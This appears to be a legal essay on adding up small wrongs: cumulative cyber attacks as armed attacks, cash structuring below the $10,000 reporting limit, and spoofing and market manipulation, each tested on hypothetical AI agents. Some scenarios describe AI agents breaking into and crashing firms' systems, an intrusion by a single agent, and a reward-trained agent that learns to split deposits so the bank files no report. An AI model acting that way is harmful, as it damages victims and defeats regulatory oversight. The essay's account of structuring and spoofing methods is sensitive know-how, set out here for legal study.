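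The International Court of Justice has been more receptive than the Security Council. Its judges evidently thought that several small attacks could together count as an armed attack, though no state has yet won a case there on that basis. In *Nicaragua*, the court asked whether some cross-border incursions amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, but knew too little about them to answer. In *Oil Platforms*, it considered a strike both "in itself" and in combination with the other attacks that the United States listed, and concluded that even cumulatively they did not seem to be an armed attack on the United States. In *Armed Activities* (2005), it remarked that Uganda's military incursion into the Democratic Republic of the Congo was not a necessary or proportionate response to the "series of transborder attacks" that Uganda complained of.

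State practice is also hard to interpret. In late 2023 the United States bombed facilities in Syria used by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and said that it was defending itself against "a series of attacks" by militias on its personnel. The attacks had done little damage, so the United States seemed to be relying on their number. Yet it claims a right to respond to any illegal use of force, however small, so it did not need to treat the attacks as one. Morello's *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* (Lieber Institute, 2024) leaves open whether the United States was preparing for a change in the character of warfare or just giving a fuller justification.

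Governments have been more explicit about cyber operations. France holds that cyberattacks which individually fall short of an armed attack may together qualify as one if their accumulation is grave enough, whether through their combined effects or through coordination by the attackers. Singapore accepts that attackers "acting in concert" may together commit an armed attack. Belgium's 2025 position requires links in time, source and cause. Just Security also lists Austria among the states that endorse the doctrine. At their 2021 summit, NATO's leaders said that the impact of significant malicious "cumulative cyber activities" might in some circumstances amount to an armed attack. Canada applies the same logic to a lesser wrong, saying that a series of cyber activities can violate territorial sovereignty even if no single activity would.

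Morello notices that these statements use the doctrine differently. Rockets fired over a border are already uses of force, and adding them up only makes them graver. Cyber operations that interrupt a service for an afternoon are usually not uses of force. To call a hundred of them an armed attack, a government must show that enough non-forcible acts together amount to force. McLaughlin argues that the acts need not all be uses of force as long as the total reaches the armed-attack threshold. Singapore's position also leaves room for this view, since it allows that operations without deaths or destruction may qualify in limited circumstances. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records agreement that smaller operations could be combined but leaves the status of non-destructive ones unresolved.

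### Adding up lesser wrongs

*Aggregating Illegality* argues that accumulation of events is the name that lawyers on the use of force give to a composite act. If so, the same method should work for related wrongs. The argument relies on a hierarchy, described by several scholars, in which every act of aggression is also an armed attack, every armed attack is a use of force, every use of force is an unlawful intervention, and every unlawful intervention violates sovereignty. All these rules protect a state's independence, so the article argues that there is no principled reason to add up acts for one and not for the others.

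Two governments have already made similar arguments before the International Court of Justice. Ecuador complained of herbicide that drifted across its border from thousands of spraying flights, and Costa Rica complained of a long campaign of dredging and clearing on land it claimed. These arguments are not rulings, but they show that governments find the idea useful.

The theory matters in practice for sovereignty because Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Norway and Thailand hold that a cyber operation violates sovereignty only if its effects are more than negligible. An attacker could target a thousand firms and stay below that level at each one. The theory isn't needed under France's position, which treats any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems as a breach of sovereignty, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of France (2019)*.

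Tams, a scholar of the law on force, warned that accumulation could produce an "open-ended license to use force". A government that wants a war can usually find enough border incidents to add together. An article in Just Security argues that the warning is no reason to reject the method for lesser wrongs, since a violation of sovereignty or an unlawful intervention does not by itself entitle the victim to use force. This answers Tams's objection about force, but a smaller danger remains. A breach of sovereignty entitles the victim to take countermeasures, which are much less dangerous than armed force, and the article recognises that a loose test could become a licence for them.

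The claim that the two doctrines are one is less secure. Article 15 determines whether and when a state has breached an obligation. A state that fires one rocket has normally breached the ban on force already. The victim counts the rockets together to determine whether it has gained a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which the commission's articles don't cover. The theory fits violations of sovereignty better than it fits armed attacks, because acts that each fall below the threshold for a violation can together amount to a breach.

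Counting many small acts as one fits the rule against intervention less well, because that rule requires an intent to coerce. A state that suffered a thousand outages would have to show that someone intended them, as a group, to coerce it.

### What links acts into a series

Similar incidents form a series only if they are linked. Belgium's three links are a reasonable starting point, and McLaughlin proposes much the same test, which requires that the acts be connected in time and cause and come from a single source.

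Closeness in time is the weakest of these links and mainly helps to prove some other connection. Article 15 allows acts to be simultaneous or years apart, and an interruption does not necessarily break the series.

Source matters much more. To an engineer, the source of an attack may be a server or a piece of malware, but to a lawyer it is whoever was responsible. The *Tallinn Manual* would combine operations if there is convincing evidence that they have the same originator, or originators acting in concert.

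Cause is also ambiguous, since two attacks may arise from the same political quarrel or the same software flaw. Only a shared quarrel provides much evidence that the attacks belong together, because unconnected criminals routinely exploit the same flaws.

A common plan is the strongest basis for treating small acts as one. A standard handbook by Gill and Fleck describes an armed attack made up of smaller incidents that share the purpose of destabilising the victim or extracting political concessions. Intent therefore matters to a test that seemed to concern only scale. In the Tallinn majority's view, a state that disables one power station may have committed an armed attack whether or not it meant to. But if a hundred smaller acts cause the same harm, the victim may have to prove a shared purpose for them to count as one attack.

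The *Duzgit Integrity* award suggests that acts don't always need a common plan to count as one. The customs office, the criminal court and the supreme court of São Tomé each applied its own procedures, and the tribunal's majority did not ask whether they had coordinated. They were all organs of one state dealing with one ship. For breaches short of an armed attack, it may be enough that one state is responsible for all the acts and they affect the same victim.

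Even when a plan exists, it is difficult to prove. Roscini, a specialist in the law of cyber operations, observes that an attacker will often try to keep the victim from noticing that the attacks are coordinated. Just Security expects AI agents to make coordination even harder to detect, because each agent may develop its own way of working and leave different traces. Investigators are at least as likely to make the opposite error and link unrelated attacks. They often infer a common author from similar methods, but agents built on one model may choose the same methods while working for strangers.

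Lawyers also have to decide what counts as one act. In the 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, a single agent took about 17,600 actions. An investigator could treat these as thousands of small acts or as one break-in. Treating them as one break-in removes the need for a doctrine of accumulation to combine them.

### Four hundred outages

Over three weeks in March, 400 small firms in State X, including bakeries, dentists and haulage companies, each lose their booking and payment systems for about three hours. Each firm loses about €500, for a total of about €200,000. AI agents cause every outage by breaking in through the same flaw in a cheap booking program and crashing it while they copy customer lists. The agents run on the same model, but each has a different operator, and the operators live in a dozen countries.

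In the first case, the acts merely coincide. The operators do not know each other, and each wanted a customer list for private reasons. The outages are close in time and have the same technical cause, but State X may not count the total against anyone under international law. The agents behaved alike because they share a model, but that does not make their operators a group. Article 15 concerns breaches by states, and here there is no state to hold responsible. The total may still be useful as evidence. The commission noted that a series of acts can help prove the character of one of them, and 400 identical crashes would help show that the model had a dangerous tendency, which might matter to a domestic court.

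In a variant of this case, the only change is that all 400 operators downloaded the same file from a criminal forum, with instructions for their agents to attack small firms in State X in the weeks before an election. At least the file's author had a plan. Whether the operators acted in concert is less clear, since following the same instructions is different from agreeing to act together. But even an openly agreed plan would not produce a composite breach of international law as long as no state was behind it. State X can treat the outages as a criminal conspiracy and ask other governments for help.

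Suppose instead that the operators have one sponsor and no shared file. State Y's intelligence service hires each of them separately and tells each which firm to disrupt. The operators still know nothing of each other. Because they act on State Y's instructions, the law treats their conduct as State Y's own, and the service's list of targets serves as the common plan. State X may therefore count all 400 outages together.

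The total would be much harder to attribute to State Y if it had only given the operators money and they had picked the targets themselves, or if its officers had posted the forum file anonymously and waited for strangers to use it. In either case, State Y would have encouraged the acts rather than directed them, and that difference matters even when the results are identical.

The sponsor might also have no plan. For example, twelve agencies of State Y might run the agents for twelve unrelated purposes, without knowing about each other. The reasoning in the *Duzgit Integrity* award favours counting the outages together as a possible violation of sovereignty, because one state is responsible for all of them. But the precedent fits less well here, since the penalties in that case all fell on one ship and the outages fell on 400 firms. For an armed attack, the outages would lack the common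 purpose described in the handbook.

Even when the acts can be counted together, their combined effect must still meet the relevant legal threshold. On Canada's approach, 1,200 hours of lost service caused by a foreign intelligence service could well violate State X's sovereignty, but it would probably not be a use of force and certainly not an armed attack. The Tallinn experts considered mere inconvenience insufficient for a use of force, and the harm here is far smaller than in the eleven-day payments outage, which was itself a debatable case.

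Forty thousand firms would be a harder case, because the scale-and-effects test sets no numerical thresholds. In *Armed Attack in Cyberspace*, Oorsprong, Ducheine and Pijpers (2021) put potential cyberattack scenarios to Dutch experts and derived suggested thresholds for the Netherlands, which they thought other countries might convert into shares of population and national income. By those thresholds, an agent would have to reach a very large number of small firms before the combined harm met the test, but a state with enough agents could reach that many.

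The timing is awkward for State X. Suppose the effects stop being negligible at the 250th outage. Once that outage happens, State Y counts as having been in breach since the first one. But after the 30th outage, State X has no breach to cite, and if it takes countermeasures then, it may itself be acting unlawfully. It also can't know whether 370 more outages are coming. It should patch the booking program, which it can do at any time.

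### Attacks on several countries at once

The outages would be harder to count together if the 400 firms were spread over ten countries and two states had sponsored the agents. Ducheine, a Dutch brigadier-general at NATO's Defence College writing in a personal capacity, examines a more violent version of this problem in *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (Lieber Institute, 2026).

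In the scenario, set on 7 December 2031, a compromised update disables Apple's payment services in Europe, and online agitators turn the anger into riots. Ransomware stops trains across the continent, but one keeps moving and collides with another, killing several people. Power and heating fail in Stockholm. Sabotage at a substation then cuts the electricity link between Sweden and Denmark, which should have provided back-up, and part of Denmark loses power as well. The evidence links the update to Belarusian internet addresses, the ransomware to a Chechen hacking group close to Russian intelligence, and the sabotage to three people with Russian and Belarusian diplomatic papers. None of the events alone is likely to be an armed attack, but NATO's governing council decides that together they are one and that members may respond with force.

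The imaginary decision adds up the effects, the victims and the attackers. Courts and scholars have already discussed adding up effects. To combine the victims, Ducheine relies on collective self-defence, since NATO's members have agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. To combine the attackers, he requires a relationship between them, such as a common goal or a campaign under some kind of unified command. He compares them to a Warsaw Pact force crossing into West Germany, for which NATO would probably have held every member of the pact responsible.

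The argument for combining injuries to different victims is the weakest. Collective self-defence allows allies to help a state that has suffered an armed attack, but this does not imply that they may combine the lesser injuries of Sweden, Italy and Britain into an armed attack that none of them has suffered. NATO's members could agree to treat their injuries as shared, but their agreement could not enlarge the right of self-defence against Russia and Belarus, which are not parties to the NATO treaty.

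The alliance might also struggle to agree. ComplexDiscovery reported that, as of early 2026, 17 allies had published their own positions on international law in cyberspace, ten were covered only by a joint European Union declaration, and five had published nothing.

The comparison with the Warsaw Pact raises a different difficulty, because the pact had a visible command, whereas the main sign of coordination in the scenario is that three things went wrong on the same day. Ducheine accepts that the evidence must be credible and reliable, and that gathering it will often take significant time. Yet on 9 December, the morning after the first clues appear, his fictional council first calls the events an armed attack.

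## Splitting conduct to stay below a limit

International law sets no number for an armed attack, so a state can't calculate exactly how many outages it could cause without committing one. Domestic law often does set a number, and people split up their conduct to stay below it. Legislatures have responded with some rules that add the parts together regardless of intent, and others that make it an offence to split something up in order to stay below the limit. US law on reporting cash transactions has both kinds of rule.

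Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer who deposits $50,000 of lawfully obtained cash has done nothing wrong. The customer cannot prevent the report by splitting the deposit between two branches in one morning. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one, whatever the customer's motives, if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. Transactions at all the bank's domestic branches count together, and weekend deposits count toward the next business day's total.

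This rule applies only to transactions at one bank on one day. A customer with $27,000 can still take $9,000 to each of three banks, and none of them has to report it. Congress closed the gap in 1986 by making structuring a crime. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, restates the regulatory definition of structuring in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). The definition covers cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the report.

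### *Ratzlaf* and the reply from Congress

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf went to a Nevada casino with $100,000 in cash to pay down a $160,000 blackjack debt. Staff told him they would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought checks for $9,500 each at different banks.

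Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, and a jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by a 5–4 vote in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). At the time, the criminal penalty applied only to people who broke the structuring rule "willfully". The rule already covered only people who acted to evade the reports, so the majority reasoned that "willfully" had to add another requirement. It held that prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

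The majority did not think that splitting cash was obviously wicked. Justice Ginsburg's opinion describes a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The opinion also gives examples of lawful splitting. An 1862 tax charged two cents on bank checks of $20 or more, and a person who owed $20 could legally avoid it by writing two $10 checks. In the 1990s taxpayers could give someone $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day without owing gift tax, because the exclusion applied to each calendar year.

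The four dissenters replied that anyone who splits cash to evade a report already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions, and so has fair warning. Congress sided with them within the year. Since 23 September 1994, prosecutors have had to prove only the purpose of evading the report, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. Before the change took effect, prosecutors dropped many cases because investigators had generally not gathered evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Williams argues in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that the stricter reading of "willful" still applies to other offences, so ignorance of the law may still be a defence to some of them.

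The business owner who makes two trips a week would therefore be committing a crime today, though the man who wrote two $10 checks committed none. Lawyers call lawful planning of this kind avoidance and unlawful planning evasion. Both people split a payment to escape a rule, and both deprived the government of something it expected. Their cases differ because Congress prohibited only the business owner's kind of splitting.

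### Proving the purpose

Few people write down that they intend to evade a report, so courts usually infer the intent. William MacPherson, a New York police officer with rental properties, deposited $258,100 at three banks over four months, in 32 deposits all below $10,000. On six days he deposited $9,000 at each bank. Prosecutors did not claim the money came from crime. They suggested he had kept it out of reach of a man who was suing him, and had begun to bank it once the case settled. The trial judge thought the evidence of intent too thin and set aside the guilty verdict. The Second Circuit restored it in *United States of America v. William Macpherson* (2005). It stressed that MacPherson already had the money and chose a much more burdensome way to deposit it. Income that arrived over the four months would have needed several deposits anyway.

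In a 2016 judgment reproduced on FindLaw, the same court held that no rational jury could find that Dewey Taylor, who owned a liquor store in Buffalo, had split deposits to evade the reports. On seven occasions he divided cash into two deposits, but he handed both to the same teller, usually within minutes, and on other days he made deposits above $10,000. The holding seems right, since a teller who takes both deposits knows that they belong together, and the bank has to add them up. The court upheld Taylor's conviction for conspiring to distribute cocaine, but that crime did not prove that he meant to evade the reports, just as MacPherson's lawful income did not excuse him.

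A structuring conviction doesn't require a long pattern of transactions. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a conviction based on two transactions on a single day, though the defendant had made others of between $5,000 and nearly $10,000 over several weeks. But amounts close to the limit prove little on their own. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from a council of US bank regulators, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. It says bank staff should not assume this is structuring, but may need to look into the customer's history. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators said that a bank need not file a suspicious activity report on transactions near the limit unless it has some reason to suspect evasion.

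### Five deposits of $9,600

Suppose an AI agent runs the back office of a furniture shop. It books the security van that carries cash to the bank, and it decides how much to send. One week the bank's records show a deposit of $9,600 every day from Monday to Friday, $48,000 in all. No day's total exceeds $10,000, so the bank files no cash report.

In the first version, the shop takes about $9,600 in cash each day, and the agent sends it to the bank before closing time. Nobody's purpose is to evade anything, even if the owner knows about the limit and is glad to be under it. Five identical sums would be odd for a shop, and the bank might ask about them, but the till records would explain them. If the shop also paid in $9,600 on Saturday, the bank would add it to Monday's deposit and report $19,200. An owner who lets that happen is plainly not arranging the deposits to avoid a report.

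In the second version, the $48,000 is already in the shop's safe, from the sale of a delivery van and some old stock. The owner tells the agent to bank it without triggering a report. This instruction meets the purpose element because it shows that the owner knew about the reports and meant to evade them. It is better evidence than prosecutors had against MacPherson. The agent's state of mind doesn't matter, just as a courier's wouldn't if he didn't know why the cash came in five bags. It also doesn't help the owner that the money is clean or that he has never heard of structuring.

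The case would be harder if the owner had only told the agent to "keep the paperwork down" and the agent had found the limit itself. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew banks have to report large cash transactions. An owner who has run a cash business for twenty years probably knows this, but one who opened last month may not.

The third version starts with the same $48,000 in the safe, but nobody mentions reports. The developer trained the agent by scoring its actions on how soon the money became available in the account, then adjusting the agent to favour actions that scored well. Deposits above $10,000 took longer because bank staff had to complete a form, so the agent learned to send smaller ones. The agent has no information about why smaller deposits clear faster.

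On these facts the purpose element is probably not met. The owner wanted the money banked, and the developer wanted it banked quickly. Even if a court attributed a purpose to the agent, that purpose would most likely be speed. The money was banked faster because no report was filed, but nobody chose to evade the report in order to save time.

Wanting a faster deposit would not excuse a person who knew that splitting it saved time by avoiding the report. That person would have the purpose of evading the report, whatever they wanted the extra day for, just as the business owner in *Ratzlaf* evaded it to reduce her risk of an audit. The third version therefore changes if the developer notices the pattern, learns that the form causes the delay, and keeps the reward because customers like fast deposits. Knowing that reports will go unfiled is not quite the same as wanting them to go unfiled, but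 a jury could infer the purpose from the developer's decision to continue.

The inference in MacPherson's case is also weaker when an agent makes the deposits. MacPherson visited three banks in a day when one would have done, and the inconvenience suggested a motive. An agent can book five vans almost as easily as one. If the shop pays a flat monthly fee for collections, splitting the cash also costs it nothing, so the pattern is much weaker evidence of anyone's motive.

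### Two rules that add up without asking why

Under the US rule on large shareholdings, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose the holding. Investors who act as a group in buying, holding or selling the shares count as one person, so three funds with 4% each must disclose 12% if they are acting together. The regulator need not show that they acted together to avoid disclosure. If the funds merely use the same AI model and it recommends the same company to each, they probably aren't a group, for much the same reason that the 400 unconnected operators in the previous section weren't.

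The federal computer-crime statute counts losses over one year towards a $5,000 threshold. In a federal prosecution, the total can include losses from a related course of conduct against other computers. An intruder therefore can't avoid the threshold just by keeping each victim's loss small, and prosecutors don't have to show that the intruder kept the losses small on purpose.

### What a designer can safely tell an agent

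A developer who wants an agent to obey a numerical limit will naturally build in a margin. Telling a self-driving car to stay below 45 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50 is sensible, because lower speeds are also safer. The same approach fails for cash deposits, because a setting that caps each one at $9,900 could be evidence of a purpose to evade the report. A cap of $1,000 might be no better. The Second Circuit relied on an earlier case in which a defendant and his associates had turned $117,000 into more than a hundred money orders of $1,000 each. He argued that these amounts were far below the limit, but the court still allowed the jury to infer that he was avoiding it.

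Staying further below $10,000 doesn't help because that figure doesn't measure harm. The harm Congress had in mind was hidden money, and small deposits can hide it better than large ones. An agent avoids that harm by depositing cash as it arrives, in whatever amounts, and letting the bank file its reports. A limit on the total of an agent's actions may suit losses or damage, but it would be pointless here because no amount of legitimate cash is too much to deposit.

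An instruction to keep well clear of the harm is not evidence of evasion, but an instruction to stay just below a limit may be, if the rule forbids people from arranging their conduct to avoid it. A fund that tells its agent never to hold more than 4.9% of a company has recorded its wish to avoid disclosure, and a family that schedules gifts on either side of New Year has recorded its wish to avoid tax. Neither rule forbids a person acting alone from having that purpose. If the fund agreed with two others that each would stop at 4.9%, the law would count their holdings together, and the same instruction would help to prove the agreement.

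In computer crime, an instruction to stay below a limit can also be evidence of intent. Suppose a gang tells its agent to keep the losses from its break-ins under $5,000 a year. No separate offence of splitting applies, but the instruction is strong evidence that the gang intended the break-ins and expected them to do damage. An instruction not to enter systems without permission would not be evidence of either.

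The number in an instruction may also have an innocent explanation. The furniture shop's insurer might cover only $10,000 of cash in the van, which would make $9,600 a prudent load. The shop's bank records would look the same as those of the owner who was evading the report, so the shop would be wise to keep a copy of the policy and note the reason beside the setting. The explanation would be less convincing if the agent sent five vans to five different banks on the same day.

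The second half of the rule is more defensible, though a harmless instruction doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour. The agent in the third version could have been told to bank cash honestly and still have learned to split it, because the reward favoured small deposits. To prevent this, the developer has to know about the limit and check whether deposits bunch just below it. The agent may also need to know about the limit to recognise when it is splitting a sum for the wrong reason, but that knowledge would also let it evade the report if asked to.

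The limit may soon change. Roland reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML reporting cutoffs* (2026) that members of Congress urged FinCEN's director in July 2026 to raise it. By September the Treasury was considering higher limits that would take account of how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). If the limit came to vary between customers, a fixed cap of $9,900 might no longer match it, but an instruction never to split a sum to avoid a report would still make sense.

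## Market manipulation and the trader's purpose

In the United States, splitting a cash deposit to avoid a report is a crime, but splitting a large share purchase to avoid driving up the price is not, because no general rule obliges a fund to tell other traders how much it wants to buy. Traders may not, however, fake demand. Under US law, whether trading counts as manipulation depends mostly on what the trader meant to do, while European Union law gives more weight to the effect of the trading on the market.

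An order book is an exchange's running list of bids to buy and offers to sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the highest bid for a share is $40.00 and the lowest offer is $40.02. A buyer in a hurry can accept the offer and pay $40.02, while a patient one can bid $40.00 and wait for a seller. Other traders watch the book because many bids and few offers suggest the price will rise. An order can therefore move the price even if it never leads to a trade.

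Spoofing misleads other traders by placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. Price manipulation is broader, because a trader can create an artificial price by other means, including real trades. Someone who holds a contract that pays more the higher oil closes might buy oil heavily in the last few minutes of trading to push up the price, losing a little on the purchases and gaining much more on the contract. Traders call this banging the close.

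### Coscia's decoys

In August 2011 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, began using two programs he had commissioned. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Ripple describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia offered five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. His program then placed large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Demand seemed to be surging, the price rose, and he sold his five contracts. The program then did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and placing offers for 184. The price fell, Coscia bought his five contracts back, and the program cancelled the large offers.

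The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's programs repeated it tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and placed more than 450,000 large orders. He made $1.4 million, or about three dollars for each large order. One firm that traded with him lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and the head of another thought it had probably lost a few hundred thousand dollars in all.

A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal he argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, replied that the difference is what the trader intends when placing the order. Coscia never wanted his large orders filled, whereas a trader who places a "fill-or-kill" order wants it filled immediately and in full, and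 accepts cancellation only if that is impossible.

The court inferred this partly from the design of the programs. Their programmer testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, when the small order was filled, or as soon as anyone began to accept a large one. Time limits are common in fast trading, but the last condition is much harder to explain, because a trader who wants 50 contracts has no obvious reason to withdraw when someone starts selling them to him.

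The trading records supported the same inference. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. According to one study, fewer than 1% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. On a second exchange, he accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent oil futures over two months. The court accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but held that a jury could easily find the intent from all of it together.

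Coscia's volume was not an element of the offence, but it made the pattern visible, and the estimated losses increased his sentence.

His lawyer also argued that the large orders were real because anyone could have accepted them, and thousands of trades did result. Some firms had asked the CFTC to exempt any order that others could accept, however briefly. The CFTC's guidance does not include that exemption, and even a partly filled order can be spoofing. The guidance does protect a trader who cancels as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. For example, a company might bid for more contracts than it needs, to be sure of covering a risk, and cancel the rest of the order once it has enough. This would not be spoofing even if the company expected to cancel most of the order, because spoofing requires more than recklessness about cancelling.

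Coscia's case was easy in one respect, because the programmer could tell the jury what Coscia had asked for. JD Supra's *First Ever Spoofing Conviction Upheld* notes that the ruling gives little guidance on traders with unusual strategies whose algorithms are less plainly designed to move the market.

### Moving a price with real orders

To prove price manipulation, the CFTC must show that the accused could influence prices, specifically intended to create an artificial price, and caused one. "Artificial" is the hardest of these terms to define, as the CFTC found when it sued Don Wilson and his trading firm, DRW.

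DRW held a large position in a thinly traded interest-rate futures contract. The exchange considered bids when setting the contract's daily settlement price, and DRW gained when that price rose. In 2011 the firm repeatedly placed bids during the minutes the exchange used to set the price. Goelman (2019), in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC*, writes that Wilson admitted trying to move the price and that he succeeded.

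The CFTC lost anyway. Judge Richard Sullivan found that DRW considered the contract underpriced and was willing to buy at the prices it bid. According to the law firm Skadden (2018), he rejected the theory that trading intended to influence a price is illegitimate in itself and makes the price artificial by definition. That theory would have merged the elements of intent and artificial price. Once the CFTC had shown that a trader intended to move the price and did so, it would not have had to prove separately that the price was artificial.

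The ruling seems right about bids like DRW's. A buyer who thinks a contract is too cheap will often want the price to rise, and the ordinary way to raise it is to bid more. DRW's bids improved the settlement price if they moved it closer to the contract's real value. By contrast, Coscia's large orders gave other traders no true information about what he wanted to buy or sell.

It is less clear how far the ruling protects someone who bangs the close. Skadden points out that the ruling conflicts with several CFTC settlements with financial institutions, which treated trading intended to affect a settlement price as attempted manipulation even if the trader was also hedging a risk on another position. Those settlements don't bind other firms, and the ruling, made by one trial judge, doesn't bind other courts. A trader who buys only to lift the closing price has no economic rationale like DRW's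 to rely on. The CFTC can also use the separate rule on the closing period, which requires only recklessness about orderly trading. The agency gives the example of a trader who builds up a large position just before the period begins.

In Wilson's case, the size of the bids relative to the market mattered. Bids too small to affect the price of a popular contract can set the price of one that hardly anyone trades. An AI agent with a modest budget could therefore be able to influence the price in a small enough market, while an agent with a much larger budget trading US government bonds might not.

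The anti-fraud rules require scienter, an intent to deceive or manipulate. The main one for shares and bonds is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and many courts hold that severe recklessness meets its scienter requirement. The CFTC's guidance cites two versions of the recklessness standard, both from federal appeals courts. In 1977 the Seventh Circuit described an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading buyers or sellers, when the defendant knows of the danger or it is too obvious to miss. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit put more emphasis on the defendant's actual state of mind. A firm that never looked at what its trading agent was doing would be easier to hold liable under the 1977 version.

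The jury also convicted Coscia under the criminal commodities fraud statute, which requires fraudulent intent and a scheme to defraud. The statute does not require a false statement, so a trader can deceive others through orders alone.

### The European Union's test

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, forbids market manipulation and attempts at it. Article 12 covers any order, trade or other behaviour that "gives, or is likely to give" false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers behaviour that secures a price at an abnormal or artificial level, or is likely to. These provisions do not mention the trader's intent, whereas the provision on spreading false information requires that the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. This contrast suggests that the drafters deliberately omitted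 a mental element for orders and trades.

Article 12 also mentions algorithmic and high-frequency trading. Such a strategy can be manipulative if it misleads the market or distorts the price by slowing or disrupting the trading system, making other people's genuine orders harder to find, or starting or exaggerating a trend.

The European Union's rules on market manipulation refer to size more openly than the US rule on spoofing does. An annex lists indicators that regulators and exchanges must take into account, including whether a person's orders make up a significant share of the day's volume, whether they change the best available price and are then withdrawn before execution, and whether a price movement soon reverses. Under the annex, these indicators do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves. For example, a pension fund selling its entire stake in a small company might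 account for half the day's volume and push the price down without misleading anyone.

Purpose still matters in two ways. Whether a bid is a false signal depends partly on whether the bidder wants the shares, so investigators will usually look for evidence of the bidder's intent. A trader can also escape liability by showing legitimate reasons, but only if the conduct follows a market practice that a national regulator has formally accepted. The trader must prove this, which would be difficult for a firm that cannot explain its agent's orders.

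For an administrative breach, national regulators must be able to fine a firm at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover for manipulation, and the regulation allows a penalty without proof of intent. Prison sentences come under a separate law, Directive 2014/57/EU, which requires most member states to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. Seriousness depends on measures of scale such as the profit, the damage to the market and how far the price moved.

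### Two lists of 4,000 bids

Suppose a fund wants to buy 50,000 shares in a medium-sized company. If it bid for all of them at once, sellers would see the demand and raise their prices. The fund's trading program therefore bids for 500 shares at a time at up to 20 prices. Whenever the market moves, it cancels bids and places new ones. By the end of the day it has placed 4,000 bids, cancelled 3,900 and bought the 50,000 shares.

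Another trader owns 50,000 shares in the same company and wants to sell them for more than the market price. Her program places 20 bids for 500 shares each, slightly below the best bid, to make demand look strong. Other buyers raise their bids, she sells to them, and the program cancels its own. This is a form of spoofing called layering. By the end of the day she too has placed 4,000 bids and cancelled 3,980 of them. Sellers filled the other 20 before the program could withdraw them.

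The fund cancelled 97.5% of its bids and the seller 99.5%. Both used small orders, left them open for a few seconds and bid at similar prices. An investigator who saw only the two lists of bids would have little reason to call one lawful and the other not, and would learn more from the rest of the trading record.

| Evidence | The fund | The layering trader |
|---|---|---|
| Trading on the other side | None | Sells while her bids are open |
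| When bids disappear | When the market moves, with new bids following | Just after a sale |
| Response when a bid is filled | Keeps buying | Withdraws the other bids |
| Demand shown in the book | Less than the real demand | More than the real demand |
| Effect of a higher price | Raises its costs | Raises her proceeds |

How the fund responds when a bid is filled is the best evidence of whether it wanted the shares. Selling while it bids suggests manipulation, but many honest firms buy and sell the same share on the same day. If the fund gains from a higher price, it has a motive to manipulate, but that may not be why it placed the orders.

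Each of the fund's bids was a genuine offer to buy. The fund kept the rest of its plans to itself, as most buyers do, and this silence gave no false signal, even if a seller would have asked for more had he known that the fund wanted 50,000 shares. The result would change if the fund also placed large offers to sell to push the price down while it bought. Those offers would be decoys like Coscia's, even though the purchase they served was lawful.

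The case becomes harder if the fund runs two agents for two clients, one buying the company's shares and the other selling them. Neither agent has information about the other, but both respond to the same price data. When the price jumps, the selling agent sells, and the buying agent cancels its bids because the shares have become too expensive. The fund's combined record shows sales followed immediately by cancelled bids, much like the layering trader's.

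This should not be spoofing in the United States, because the buying agent's client wanted the shares and the fund meant to get them. The fund's best evidence would be that the buying agent bid again when the price settled and ended the day with the shares. Under European Union rules, the bids were also an honest signal of demand, though the fund should expect questions about them. The problem would be more serious if the fund noticed that the cancellations helped its selling client and began to time them for that purpose.

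### When no trader means to mislead

In the examples so far, a person wanted either to trade or to deceive. In a five-part series in June and July 2026, Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argued that AI agents can produce manipulative trading without such a person. According to Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), he wrote that the manipulation doctrine has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", and that agents threaten this assumption "in a particularly direct way". In the second article, he attributed the wider problem to the legal system's dependence on finding out who decided what, and why.

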